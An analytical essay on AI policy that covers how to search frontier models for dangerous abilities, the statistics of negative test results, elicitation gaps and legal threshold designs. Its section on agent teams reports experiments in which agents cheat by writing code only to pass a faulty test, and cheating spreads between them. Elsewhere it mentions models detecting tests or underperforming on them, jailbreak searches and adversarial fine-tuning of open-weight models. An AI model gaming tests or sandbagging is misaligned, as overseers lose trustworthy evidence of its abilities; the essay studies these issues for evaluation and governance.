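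Experts can also explore a model to measure a known danger. In Anthropic's biology exercise, more than a dozen experts worked with the model on every stage of making a weapon. They were free to choose their questions, but Anthropic had already named the ability it was measuring. The experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. The median rating was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would be a meaningful sign that the model might have reached the company's higher biological level.

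Once a search has found an ability, testers need to turn it into an ordinary measurement. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla fixed the flaws, Anthropic made the task into a repeatable test, with 50 types of crash as starting points and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but nearly all of its successes relied on the same two flaws.

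Success that depended on two lucky flaws would show a much narrower ability than general skill at attacking browsers, so Anthropic removed those flaws and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and across the tests it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one. Harding and Sharadin's advice to vary the question applies here, because success is better evidence of an ability when it persists after the task changes.

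Software can do part of this follow-up work. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains that Petri now connects to Bloom, a tool that takes a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to test it. Researchers can use Petri to search broadly when they don't know what they will find, then use Bloom to examine a known behaviour in depth.

### Turning a search into a rule

Lawmakers can't write "if a model has ability X, its developer must do Y" when nobody knows what X is. They can require the developer to search, to report what it finds, and to act if a discovery could cause enough harm, whatever the ability turns out to be. The EU Code of Practice already requires companies to identify further risks, but it leaves them to decide much of how to search. A more specific clause might read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

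A rule could require the developer of a covered model to search it for dangerous abilities missing from the developer's published list, before its staff begin using the model widely and again before public release, and to monitor the model's use in between. Experts from at least five fields would have to explore the model for at least 1,000 hours in total, choosing their own tasks. The developer would also have to run an automated search using at least two different models as searchers, including one from another company, and at least 0.1% as many operations as the model's training. All searchers would need access to suitable tools and to a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Within 30 days of each search, the developer would have to report to the regulator how it searched and every new ability it confirmed, including those it considers harmless. If a new ability could plausibly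 contribute to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, the developer could not give more people access until an independent panel found the safeguards adequate.

A "covered model" could be any model above a compute threshold. The harm figures in the fifth paragraph match those in California's SB 53, but the clause leaves out SB 53's list of things the model must be doing.

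The first paragraph covers use by the developer's own staff because important behaviour has appeared there. Before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked it for 24 hours, with about a dozen assessments running in parallel. The check missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic concluded that the deadline had pushed testers towards the most blatant failures, and that a small group could not try as many situations as the whole staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) similarly reported that OpenAI had paused internal use of a long-running model after seeing failures that its tests had not captured.

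The reporting duty also needs precise wording. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared several companies' reports on chemical and biological tests. All the reports were weak on detailed elicitation conditions and examples of the test material. A regulator can't tell a thorough search from a quick one without knowing which tools the model had and how many attempts it was given. Some examples would be dangerous to publish, so the clause requires the report to go to the regulator, not the public.

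### Who judges severity

Under the fifth paragraph, the developer is the first to decide whether a new ability could plausibly contribute to a disaster. A company about to release a product has an obvious reason to conclude that the ability could not. The law could instead require the developer to send every confirmed discovery to the panel, which would be safer but slow. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,330 tasks from GPT-4o's first run would need more than 220 hours, most of it spent on puzzles and creative writing. A reasonable compromise is for the regulator to read the full list and choose which items go to the panel.

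The panel also needs a voting rule, because experts will disagree about an ability that nobody has studied. A short pause could require only a few votes, perhaps two out of nine, since the developer can resume the release if the worry proves mistaken. A long delay should require a majority and written reasons.

A test based on the size of the harm avoids naming abilities, but it excludes some serious harms, such as the sexualised images made with Grok. Lawmakers could add other kinds of harm, but they would then have a new list to keep up to date.

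### Who pays

It makes sense for the developer to pay, since it profits from the model and has the hardware. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the automated search would take at least 3.6 × 10^22 operations. That is about 64,000 hours on A100 chips running at half their peak speed, or roughly $100,000 at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. A thousand hours of expert time at $200 an hour would cost twice as much. Both costs are small compared with the cost of training such a model, though checking the results properly could cost far more than either.

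An outside tester who depends on the developer for the next contract may hesitate to report something that would delay a release. To make testers more independent, developers could pay into a common fund that the regulator would use to assign testers to each model. The developer would still have to give those testers early access to a model without safeguards, which creates a security risk. There may also be too few qualified people outside the companies to do the work.

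### What counts as enough effort

A company can report its search effort as a number. OpenAI said it had devoted more than 700,000 hours of A100-equivalent computing to finding "universal jailbreaks" for its GPT-5.6 models, about eleven times the minimum in the example above. OpenAI was looking for weaknesses in its safeguards, not new abilities, but it could report the effort of a search for new abilities in the same way.

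A rule that sets only the total number of operations lets the developer choose how long each attempt runs. If the model in the example has 400 billion active parameters, 3.6 × 10^22 operations are enough for it to generate about 45 billion tokens. The developer could divide these into 45,000 attempts of a million tokens each or 450 attempts of 100 million. A good rule would require both short and long attempts. Short attempts cover more subjects, but long ones are more likely to reveal abilities like those of Mythos Preview, which was still improving when it reached its token limit.

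If the minimum is tied to training compute, a developer that trains an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations would have to do only a tenth of the automated searching. A fixed minimum would prevent this, but lawmakers would have to raise it as computing became cheaper.

Another option is to make the developer keep searching until, say, fewer than 5% of proposed tasks are new. In GPT-4o's first run, 20% were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the developer would have had to continue. But a developer could reach 5% quickly by using a searcher that keeps proposing the same tasks. Requiring two searchers, as the sample clause does, makes this harder. The regulator could also plant a hidden behaviour in a copy of the model, as in *AuditBench*, and check whether the developer's search finds it.

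## What it shows when a search finds nothing

If a developer searches a model thoroughly and finds no new dangerous ability, the result is useful but weaker evidence than a discovery would have been. A model that reliably succeeds at a task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had bad luck, too little time or the wrong tools.

### What a run of failures can rule out

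Luck is the easiest explanation to check, because testers can calculate how likely a model with a given success rate is to fail every trial. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of 300 independent trials. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

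The same arithmetic gives the chance that testers will notice a rare ability. If an ability works once in 100 attempts on average, the probability that it appears at least once in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

| Independent attempts | Chance of seeing an ability that works 1% of the time | Upper limit on the success rate if every attempt fails (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
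| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

Ruling out a low success rate is expensive. If a model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, a million attempts by users would produce about 1,000 successes. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a success. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a long attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At that price, three million attempts would cost about $30 million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that below some rate of harm, finding no harmful results in any affordable test is uninformative, and that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

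Testers can sometimes learn more than they would by counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a dangerous answer. The highest probabilities they observe rise predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. But this method requires testers to know which behaviour they are looking for.

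*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, notes that the limits in the table's last column require independent trials that resemble real use. Three hundred attempts at one task are not independent if a missing program makes all of them fail. Three hundred different tasks are better, but the 1% limit then applies to the average success rate across tasks, so a model that always succeeds at one task in 200 could still be under it. In either case the limit applies only to tasks like those tested, so three hundred failures to break into a web browser are little evidence about whether a model can break into a power station's systems.

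Dangerous projects usually take several steps, and multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that the steps succeed independently. Suppose a model completes one step of an attack 10% of the time and another 20% of the time. Multiplying gives 2% for the whole attack. But if both steps depend on the same skill, the successes may coincide, and the true rate could be as high as 10%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical guarantees about multi-step tasks rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

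The zeros that companies publish are hard to compare for the same reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one from each of several developers. In these results, OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges with between five and 30 attempts. If a company reports 0% without giving the number of trials, there may still have been some successes, because the company may have rounded down.

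### Estimating what the search missed

The calculations so far concern a single known ability. When testers search for unlisted abilities, they also want to know how much they missed. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, based on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of things a search found exactly once by the number of probes. The result is roughly the chance that the next probe will show something new.

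Suppose testers make 2,000 probes and each shows one ability. Many abilities turn up repeatedly, but 60 turn up only once. The chance that the next probe shows something new is then about 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. The testers could easily have missed an ability that turned up only once, so a large number of these suggests that they missed others. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used a refined version of this method to estimate how much language models know but have not yet shown, extrapolating from 100,000 queries to another ten million.

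The estimate assumes that every probe is an independent random draw from one fixed distribution, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states in its formal definition. Searches of AI models rarely meet this assumption. Human testers follow up promising results, so each probe depends on the ones before it. Lu and colleagues' automated search discards tasks that resemble earlier ones, which inflates the share of tasks seen only once. Developers may also update the model or its tools during the search.

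Testers also have to decide what counts as one ability. If they treat attacks on two browsers as two abilities, each seen once, both count towards the 60. If they treat the attacks as one ability seen twice, it doesn't count. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows that the same data can give different estimates depending on how finely researchers group the items.

The standard estimate allows for only one failure per probe, but a long session with an agent may reveal several. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) replaces it with an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure. This limit stays valid when one session contains several failures, and no matter when the testers decide to stop.

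Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the search that produced it. If no probe gave the model a particular tool, the 3% leaves out everything the model could do with that tool. The estimate also counts a talent for crosswords and a talent for designing toxins equally. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether to continue a search than for declaring a model safe.

### How much testers have underestimated models

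More trials don't make up for weak elicitation. If a model fails because it runs out of time, another 300 trials with the same time limit will only make the testers more confident in a wrong answer.

AISI has measured how much a model's token budget affects its hacking ability. It uses a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' time horizon from about two hours to about 14. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

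The gains vary greatly by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the usual token budgets and let the models submit many answers to each task. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged across the models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) and new budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
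|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. Budgets for the two programming benchmarks were already large, which probably explains why raising them further did so little. HealthBench scores also hardly improved, even though the starting budget was small. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. A failed hacking test on a small budget is therefore especially weak evidence that a model can't hack.

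Letting models answer repeatedly raised scores on every benchmark, sometimes by much more when they got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right. A hacker gets that kind of feedback automatically, by seeing whether each attempt works.

Extra effort does not always improve results. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with the specialised programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models, and found no significant improvement over METR's own general-purpose software. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget to 32 million barely changed the result. This is consistent with the small gains on the programming benchmarks, since METR's original budget was already eight million tokens.

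Further training can improve a model's results more than better tools do. METR (2024) found that OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate on 195 tasks from about 5% to about 30%. METR's own improvements to the prompts and tools added eight percentage points, which was within the margin of error. Testers who examine a model before its developer has finished training it may therefore miss most of its ability.

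Outsiders can also train a model further if its developer publishes the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that tests of such a model should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing its gpt-oss models, trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

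The extra training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the model with extra training beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. Even with the extra training, the model fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

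The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The model had never refused those tasks, and browsing rarely helped. The model failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but hardly on a live system without someone noticing.

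OpenAI concluded that the model was below its High level in both fields and released it. This result is much better evidence than a failure by the ordinary model would have been, because skilled people had tried hard to make the model succeed. They still noted that they might have fallen short because their training data was small and contained no real zero-day attacks, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

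Agents may also leave part of their budget unused. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* reports that several agents stop after two to four hours on a benchmark that gives them ten hours to train a small model, although longer runs tend to score higher. A test can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. The Decoder reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate, close to the most METR's tasks could measure.

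### Wrong answer keys

A model can also solve a problem and be marked wrong. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, solved 49. The researchers first thought it had got several more wrong, but they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected their solutions, all of Astra's answers to those problems proved right.

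Errors in older benchmarks can be much more common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of 98 GPT-5.6 Sol answers that had been marked wrong, the audit attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. Without the faulty questions, the model's average score rose from 47% to 79%.

Graders can also be too generous, as Lu and colleagues' automated judge was. But wrong answer keys will hide more ability as models overtake the experts who write the keys. Testers tend to recheck a surprising success. If a threshold depends on the result, they should also have experts recheck a sample of the failures.

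### Behaviour that appears in groups

Most evaluations examine one agent at a time, although companies increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that tested whether cheating spreads between them. The agents wrote code for programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

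In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when a reviewer rejected cheats, with 34% of agents copying a cheat after the reviewer had seen it.

Part of the difference came from the wording of the instructions. Teams had read that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When single agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do so. A careful test of single agents could have found this effect. But seeing one accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the experiments' main model, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

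Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But every agent in the networks followed the rule on the next problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted throughout, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These experiments measured propensity more than ability. They covered only one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. But a teammate's cheat also showed the other agents a method that worked, and agents could pass on a dangerous technique in the same way. A developer that plans to sell teams of agents should therefore test the agents in teams.

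### Margins, retests and testing after release

Models may also detect that they are being tested, or underperform on the test, so even a well-designed search can give false reassurance. The usual responses are to leave a safety margin, repeat the tests, and keep testing after release.

A developer that uses a safety margin acts before its test results reach the threshold. METR proposed a margin to cover improvements that the developer makes before the next round of tests, or that outsiders make, especially if they steal the model. Anthropic formerly required a model to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, but didn't give a number for this margin.

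AISI's measurements suggest how large the margin might need to be. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The leading models would look safe when tested with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, managing tasks of about two hours, but with 50 million tokens they would manage tasks of about 14 hours, well over the threshold. A developer that tests only with the smaller budget would need a sevenfold margin, so it would have to act once a model could manage tasks of little more than an hour.

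A margin that wide would also catch many models that gain little from more tokens. At roughly $10 an attempt, testing with the larger budget is usually the better choice. AISI now tests at several budgets and checks whether the score is still rising. If it is, the score is only a lower bound, and the developer needs either a test with a larger budget or a margin. Even 50 million tokens may not be enough, because the newest models scored higher with more than 100 million.

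A margin also has to cover progress until the next test. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models have exceeded that trend. At that pace, the time horizon grows about 2.4-fold in six months and nearly sixfold in a year. A developer that keeps up with the frontier and tests twice a year would therefore need a margin of at least 2.4-fold just to cover growth between tests. Monthly tests would cut this to about 1.2-fold, but would cost more and take up more of scarce experts' time.

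Developers should also retest models they have not changed, because better tools and cheaper tokens keep letting users get more out of the same model. They should therefore report a negative result with the budget and tools they used and an expiry date. A major new tool is a reason to repeat the tests before that date.

Testing after release can find behaviours too rare to show up in any practical test beforehand. If a behaviour appears once in a million requests, a service that handles ten million requests a day will produce about ten cases a day. The company still has to recognise them, which is hard when nobody has named the behaviour, but it can search its records, run new tests on anything suspicious, and restrict the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control. It therefore has to do more testing before release, including the kind of hostile training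 OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, and leave a wider safety margin for what those tests miss.

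## Thresholds based on general ability or on the size of the developer

Lawmakers who require a thorough search still have to decide whose models need one. They can do this without naming any ability, by covering models that come close to the best available or companies that earn or spend a lot.

### Comparing a model with the best available

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced ones. The Act does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, which tests to use, or how closely a model must match those models. The compute threshold usually determines a model's classification without these questions being answered. Maldonado prefers this kind of relative definition to a fixed number because it can keep the category small as models improve. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),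 the US government's AI testing body, to write one based on the abilities relevant to the risks.

The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. A model released in December 2026 therefore has to outperform every model that was widely deployed by December 2025. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so it would not count among the models that other developers' models have to outperform.

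*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition to decide which companies need independent audits. It covers general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks. The definition includes the software around a model, but unlike the Forum's, it has no separate criterion for a model that stands out only on a dangerous skill.

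Relative definitions cover efficient models that a count of operations misses. But a developer cannot know before training whether its model will qualify, because that depends on what competitors release in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues accept that proxies such as compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable. A relative definition also always covers some developer, however limited the best models are. In 2019, it would have covered language models that could barely keep a story consistent for a page.

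### How a composite score works

Establishing that one model is a year behind another requires measuring both on the same scale. A single benchmark is often too hard for the older model or too easy for the newer one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which METR used in Anthropic's version, avoids this problem by using many benchmarks.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced it for AI models, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve:

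expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
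| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI's software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best explain all the known scores. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating, since a score near 0% or 100% gives little information. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a single figure and a range of plausible values.

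METR's time horizon uses a more tangible unit, the time a task takes skilled people. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on its index corresponded to roughly a doubling of this horizon when the index launched.

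### A legal threshold set on the index

Suppose a law covers every general-purpose model with an ECI of 150 or more, and a new model scores 60% on WeirdML and 75% on ARC-AGI. Rearranging the formula gives the capability that each score implies, where p is the score:

C = D + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

WeirdML implies 150.5 and ARC-AGI implies 150.6. If two more benchmarks agree, the law covers the model, by about half a point.

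A score of 57% on WeirdML would have implied 148.9 for the model. A difference of three percentage points can come from luck, a different prompt or a smaller token budget, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to keep the budget small. The law would also have to specify how to treat a model whose plausible range runs from, say, 148 to 153.

Epoch AI also refits the index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly even though nobody has retested the model. The two anchor scores may change as well. Researchers can tolerate such changes, but under a legal threshold, a company could go from above the line to below it within days. Lawmakers would have to specify a dated version of the index and decide whether they want a private research group's choice of benchmarks to determine who has legal duties.

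A relative threshold, such as a rule covering models up to a year behind the best one, avoids choosing a fixed score such as 150 but requires a way to convert time into points. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. This implies that the frontier was gaining about two points a month, so a model a year behind would be about 24 points behind. If the best available model scores 170, the one-year rule would cover models scoring about 146 or higher.

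If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the 24-point range spans nearly five doublings, and a model at the bottom could manage tasks only about a twenty-eighth as long as the leader's. If progress ran at half the speed for a year, the range would shrink to 12 points. The rule would then probably cover far fewer models, even though no model had become safer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem with thresholds based on time.

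### Benchmarks that wear out

Models also improve until the tests can no longer measure their progress. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, and that Epoch AI had declared it saturated.

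Suppose lawmakers had set a threshold of 50% on that tier in July 2025, intending to cover only models far beyond any then available. Fourteen months later the leading model, Astra, scored 97.6%. The threshold would still have classified Astra as they intended, but other models would soon pass it too, and raising it would not help much with so little room left at the top. FrontierMath was unusually hard when it came out, yet it lasted only a little over a year. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

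A composite score stays useful longer than a single benchmark because its makers can add new benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones, provided that some models have been tested on both. But different composites can rank the same models differently. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index made of ten tests and a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but the two models were level on the Progress Index (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). A law that depends on whether one model matches another therefore has to specify which index to use.

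### General ability and hacking ability

An accurate general score may still be a poor guide to a particular danger. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. In Moonshot's own test of attacks on genuine software weaknesses, the released model failed at 19% of the tasks, twice the 9.5% failure rate of a version that had kept the material. On a general coding test, the released model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

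So a developer can lower one dangerous ability while keeping a model near the frontier, but in this case the reduction was small. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks, and the rest of the new training raised the score far more than the cuts lowered it. Someone who downloads the model could also try to train the missing material back in.

Kimi K3 is a clearer example of a model whose hacking ability lags behind its general ability. By Raschka's calculation, it was only 95 days behind the closed models on the Progress Index at its release. But it did much worse than the leading models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice. The best models did so in 20 attempts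 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best US models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained few examples of advanced hacking.

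Hacking ability can also run ahead. On an index made only of hacking benchmarks, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*

The delay before open-weight models catch up therefore depends on the ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both measured this delay for hacking.

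| Ability | Source and date | How far the leading open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

The dates and models differ, which may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's October figure, for instance, came out before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models?* put the delay at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

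A one-year rule would cover the leading open-weight models on all of these measures. A six-month rule would cover them much less reliably. It would include Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability but might miss GLM-5.3 on hacking. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, two days after its release, so the rule would stop covering it within a week.

Regulators could set a separate threshold on Epoch AI's hacking index, but only after someone had identified hacking as a danger. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead replaces the single score with separate scores for four skills. This would make a model's strengths and weaknesses easier to see, but lawmakers would have to decide what level of each skill is too high.

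### When a dangerous model falls behind

Every model eventually falls below a relative threshold. In the earlier example, the leader scores 170 and the threshold is 146. Suppose a model that scores 160 can guide a novice through making a virus. The threshold rises by two points a month and passes this model after seven months. The developer's duties then end, although the model is as capable as before.

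One defense of this is that danger depends on the world as well as the model. Seven months later, software companies may have used stronger models to find and fix the flaws that the old model could exploit, and companies that make DNA to order may have improved their screening. If other models offer the same help by then, guarding one old model may not protect anyone.

The delay before open-weight models catch up at hacking gives defenders some time to prepare, but not much. AISI found that the delay had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 and warns that defenders have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Publishing a security fix can even help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned public fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks, for roughly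 $1,000 each.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think strong hacking abilities can be kept from malicious users. The call is also some evidence that many organisations were not yet prepared.

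The defence is weaker still for biology. Under a one-year rule, the duties last 12 months for every danger, counted from the day a leading model first reached that level. A browser maker can ship an update in days, but building up vaccine production or screening can take years. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. The duties would therefore end at about the time anyone with a good home computer could run a model with the same ability.

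### California's revenue test

Lawmakers can avoid these measurements by basing thresholds on the developer's size. California's SB 53 does so only in part, because its revenue test applies only to companies that already qualify as frontier developers under its compute test. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law's duties fall only on large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

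The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. Even at $100 million, *SB 53 FAQs* counted only two developers known to meet both tests.

The revenue test is easy to apply and hard to dispute because companies already keep records of their revenue. But revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models, yet have only the lighter duties because it sold nothing. The test also takes effect late. A company whose sales rise sharply in February does not become a large developer until the following January, and it may release several models in between.

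### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want regulation to focus mainly on the company. Their sample clause covers any developer, even a start-up with no sales, that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems, and expect that group to change more slowly than the models do.

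Part of their argument is that testing a single model would not reveal some dangers. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models can also be more dangerous together. A highly capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons could work with a weaker model that has it.

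A company-wide rule also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that, instead of reporting on each new model, companies could report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency they have found in anything they are training, storing or using. A company that the law covers regardless of what it finds also has less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities.

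Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier through its maker's later actions. They supervise a whole bank because its failures can make a safe product risky overnight. The bank comparison fits a model that a company runs on its own computers, where it can change the safeguards at any time. It fits open-weight models badly because, as with a drug that has left the factory, the developer no longer controls a model that others have downloaded.

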